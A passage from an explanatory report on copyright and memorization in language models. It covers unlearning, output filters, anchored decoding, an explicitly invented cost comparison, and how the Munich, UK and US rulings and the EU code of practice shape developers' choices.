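He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) developed a practical version in *Anchored Decoding*. They trained a safe model only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the software blends the safe model's probabilities with those of an ordinary model, within a fixed limit on how far the result can differ from the safe model. This closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the two models. With Llama 3.1 70B, the method needed about a tenth more computing to generate text and didn't change Llama's weights.

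### Unlearning

If unlearning worked reliably, a developer could comply with an order like those from Munich without retraining its model from scratch. It would train the finished model a little further to stop it from producing the songs. But it is difficult to show that this extra training has removed the songs from the model.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. The models passed tests at the usual 16 bits per weight, but forgotten content returned when the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits, which companies often do to save memory. Compression rounds the weights, which can undo the small changes that unlearning makes. None of the seven methods combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. But *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method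 that kept verbatim recall of news and books low after 4-bit compression.

A model can also start reproducing text again after further training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. By the paper's measure, the original version reproduced up to 92% of a book. Meta's instruction-trained version reproduced 10.5–24.5% of the books tested, but further training on other books raised this to 50–80%. Cooper has criticised the measure for counting matches as short as five words, so these percentages are probably too high. The fall and recovery still suggest that Meta's training had mostly hidden the text rather than removed it.

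Any model can learn a text with further training, so a developer could object that relearning a text doesn't show the model had kept it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore compares how fast an unlearned model recovers the material with how fast a model that never had it learns it. Faster recovery suggests that some trace of the material remained in the weights. A court could use the same comparison to check a developer's claim to have removed a song.

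Unlearning can also remove too much. Zhang, Yu and colleagues point out in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) that a model may lose facts from a work as well as its wording, though copyright does not protect facts.

### Output filters

A simple filter checks each new token and rejects it if it would complete a sequence from a list of protected texts. This stops exact repetition, but a paraphrase or small edit can get past it, as *SCOPE* (2025) notes. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that finds long quotations in a finished answer, has a model rewrite them, and refuses to answer if that fails. They tested it on news articles:

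| Protection | Longest match with the original |
|---|---|
| None | 542 characters |
| Instruction not to copy | 542 characters |
| Simple filter | 73 characters |
| Filter with rewriting | 54 characters |

The model answered factual questions about as well with the rewriting filter as without it. But rewriting does not always avoid infringement, because German copyright covers recognisable altered versions of a work and a US court has let a claim over plot summaries proceed.

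A filter also needs a record of the works it should block. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of the books its filter recognises, because the filter names the book when it finds a match. But a filter can use compact fingerprints instead, as Zhang and colleagues' does. People who run downloaded weights on their own computers can leave the filter out.

### How each legal answer affects a developer's choices

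The table simplifies the rulings into four possible rules. The High Court, for example, has not considered a model shown to contain a particular work.

| Legal answer | Reduce memorization | Filter outputs | License | Host or train abroad | Replace recall with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and outputs are both copies (Munich) | Helps with both | Helps with outputs only | Can cover both | Helps little | Helps only if the weights are free of the work |
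| Weights are not copies (High Court) | Helps with outputs | Helps with outputs | Less necessary for an imported model | Training abroad helps a lot | Creates new copies to defend |
| Only shown outputs weigh against the developer (2025 US rulings) | Helps | Helps, usually at lower cost | Less necessary for training | Helps little | Creates new copies to defend |
| Retrieved text is judged by the answer (Advocate General) | Makes little difference | Helps | Necessary for long extracts | Helps little | Helps if answers give only facts |

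Under the Munich rule, a developer that filters "Atemlos" out of its answers still has the song in its weights, and may infringe by storing the model in Germany. Reducing memorization addresses the copies in both the weights and the outputs. A licence that covers both can do the same. Training in the United States did not protect Suno, and moving its servers out of Germany would remove only the copy stored there. A developer could let its chatbot fetch lyrics from a website, but the developer would still have to keep them out of the weights and get permission to display them.

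The High Court's rule rewards training abroad most, because a developer can then import the model without importing an infringing copy. The developer needs no licence for that import but may need one to train in the United Kingdom. Filtering and reducing memorization both lower the remaining risk from outputs. Reducing memorization also keeps the developer closer to the facts of Getty's case, in which nobody had shown that the weights contained the pictures. Retrieval would create copies that the ruling did not consider.

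In the United States, Judge Alsup counted Anthropic's filters in the company's favour while assuming that its models contained nearly complete books. A developer that expects other judges to follow Alsup has little legal reason to pay to prevent memorisation if a filter works equally well. Liu and colleagues warn that a filter may lose its legal value once people learn to get round it. The developer may not need a licence for training, but it has reason to buy its books, since the claims over pirated copies survived. It would gain little by training abroad while US judges are approving training, and US law would still apply to outputs shown to US users. The developer would need a separate defence for text that the system fetches for an answer.

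Advocate General Szpunar's approach to retrieval depends on what the answer takes from the page, so memorization hardly matters. Filtering is fairly easy in retrieval because the system has the page and can check the answer against it. Filtering may also count as an effective countermeasure when a court decides whether the provider is responsible. A publisher's licence lets the provider show long extracts or use articles behind a paywall. Using servers abroad is unlikely to help a service that offers its answers to EU users. A provider is safest if it uses freely available articles and states their facts in new words.

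### An invented cost example

In an invented example, a model would memorize 1,000 protected works if its developer did nothing. A filter costs €2 million and blocks 90% of the works that users could otherwise get. Prevention during training costs €10 million and leaves 50 works in the weights. The developer's expected liability is €20,000 for each work that users can get, plus another €20,000 for each work in the weights if the weights also count as copies.

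| Measure | Works in the weights | Works users can get | Total cost if only outputs count | Total cost if weights count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | €20 million | €40 million |
| Filter | 1,000 | 100 | €4 million | €24 million |
| Prevention | 50 | 50 | €11 million | €12 million |
| Both | 50 | 5 | €12.1 million | €13.1 million |

The filter is the cheapest choice under the US rule, and prevention is the cheapest under the Munich rule. The developer would choose prevention over the filter if it cost less than €3 million under the US rule or less than €22 million under the Munich rule.

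The risk of a ban gives developers more reason to keep protected works out of a model's weights. Suppose each work in the weights has a 0.1% chance of leading to an order that forces the developer to spend €30 million on a new model. The expected cost of such an order is about €19 million with 1,000 works in the weights and about €1.5 million with 50.

However, the Munich judges inferred what was in the weights from the outputs, so a good filter may also hide the evidence. If the filter kept claimants from proving 80% of the copies in the weights, the total cost of filtering under the Munich rule would fall from €24 million to €8 million, less than the cost of prevention. The Munich rule therefore encourages prevention only if claimants have another way to find out what the weights contain.

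The broad reading of the Munich court's statements on the text and data mining (TDM) exception would also weaken the incentive to reduce memorization. A developer that cut the number of memorized works from 1,000 to 50 would still lose the exception for its whole corpus.

### Unwanted incentives

A claimant who doesn't know what a developer used for training has to guess which works to test, which gives developers a reason to disclose less about their training data. Even before the Munich rulings, Hernández-Cano and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of open-weight models often reveal little about their training data beyond its size. But secrecy also carries legal risks. The Munich court required Suno to prove where it had obtained each work, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

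Developers may also avoid testing for memorization, because a claimant could use the results against them. In the United States, knowledge of the problem could help prove wilful infringement, which raises the maximum damages per work. But ignorance did not protect OpenAI in Munich, where the judges found it at least negligent because memorization was already a known problem. Keller reads that ruling as requiring developers to show that their models do not store protected works, which they can hardly do without testing. Good results can also help a developer win a case, as they did for Meta in Kadrey. Developers that expect bad results therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid testing.

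Independent researchers could lose access for similar reasons. They need either a model's weights or a service that lets them send many prompts. Liu and colleagues used two companies' own services for training models further. A company could restrict such services or forbid extraction in its terms of use. Courts can counter this by ordering disclosure, and Simmons & Simmons expect internal documents to play an important role in these cases, but the public may never learn what the parties find. A developer that publishes its model's weights faces the most scrutiny, but if it has prevented memorization, it can use that openness in its defence.

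Finally, models may become worse at quoting. The goldfish loss does not distinguish protected works from unprotected ones, so Apertus cannot recite most of the Gutenberg books planted in its corpus. A filter can also block lawful uses. According to the Wolters Kluwer essay, ChatGPT would not output the disputed lyrics even when asked to translate the parts of the Munich judgment that quote them. Developers can limit the damage by applying the goldfish loss only to high-risk sources, as Hans and colleagues suggest. For exact quotations from works in the public domain, a system can retrieve a reliable edition, which is safer than relying on the model's recall.

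### The EU code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, including those on copyright. Its copyright chapter asks signatories to do two things about infringing outputs:

- use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way
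- prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, alert users to that prohibition in the documentation.

These commitments apply whether the signatory uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. They concern outputs, so a developer could arguably meet the first one with a good filter even if the model's weights still contained songs that the Munich court would treat as copies.

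According to Simmons & Simmons, the Munich court rejected Suno's defence based on the AI Act and cited official guidance that following the code does not by itself prove compliance with EU copyright law. PPC Land says this removes a defence that developers had signalled they would use. Following the code may still help developers in other ways. For example, if the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's test for a provider's responsibility, the code's safeguards could serve as evidence that a developer took appropriate countermeasures.

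### What developers have changed so far

The clearest documented change caused by a copyright case is Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers, which concerns Claude's outputs, not its training. ChatGPT's refusal to output the lyrics from the GEMA case may be another example, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown whether the lawsuit, a newer model or a general filter caused it.

Some developers have also reduced memorization during training, but they did so before the first Munich ruling. Nvidia removed near-duplicates from its mathematics dataset partly to reduce memorization. Google found less memorization in each newer generation of its Gemma models, which *VaultGemma* attributes to changes in their design and training. The Apertus project adopted the goldfish loss to limit memorization and filtered its corpus with the AI Act in mind.

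Legal caution shows in at least one technical report. In a footnote, *VaultGemma* denies that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. Google still published its memorization results, which is some evidence against the prediction that developers will stop testing.

No developer is publicly known to have changed how it trains models because of the Munich rulings. Higher courts could still reject the finding about weights, so developers that expect this have a reason to use filters now and postpone more expensive changes to training.
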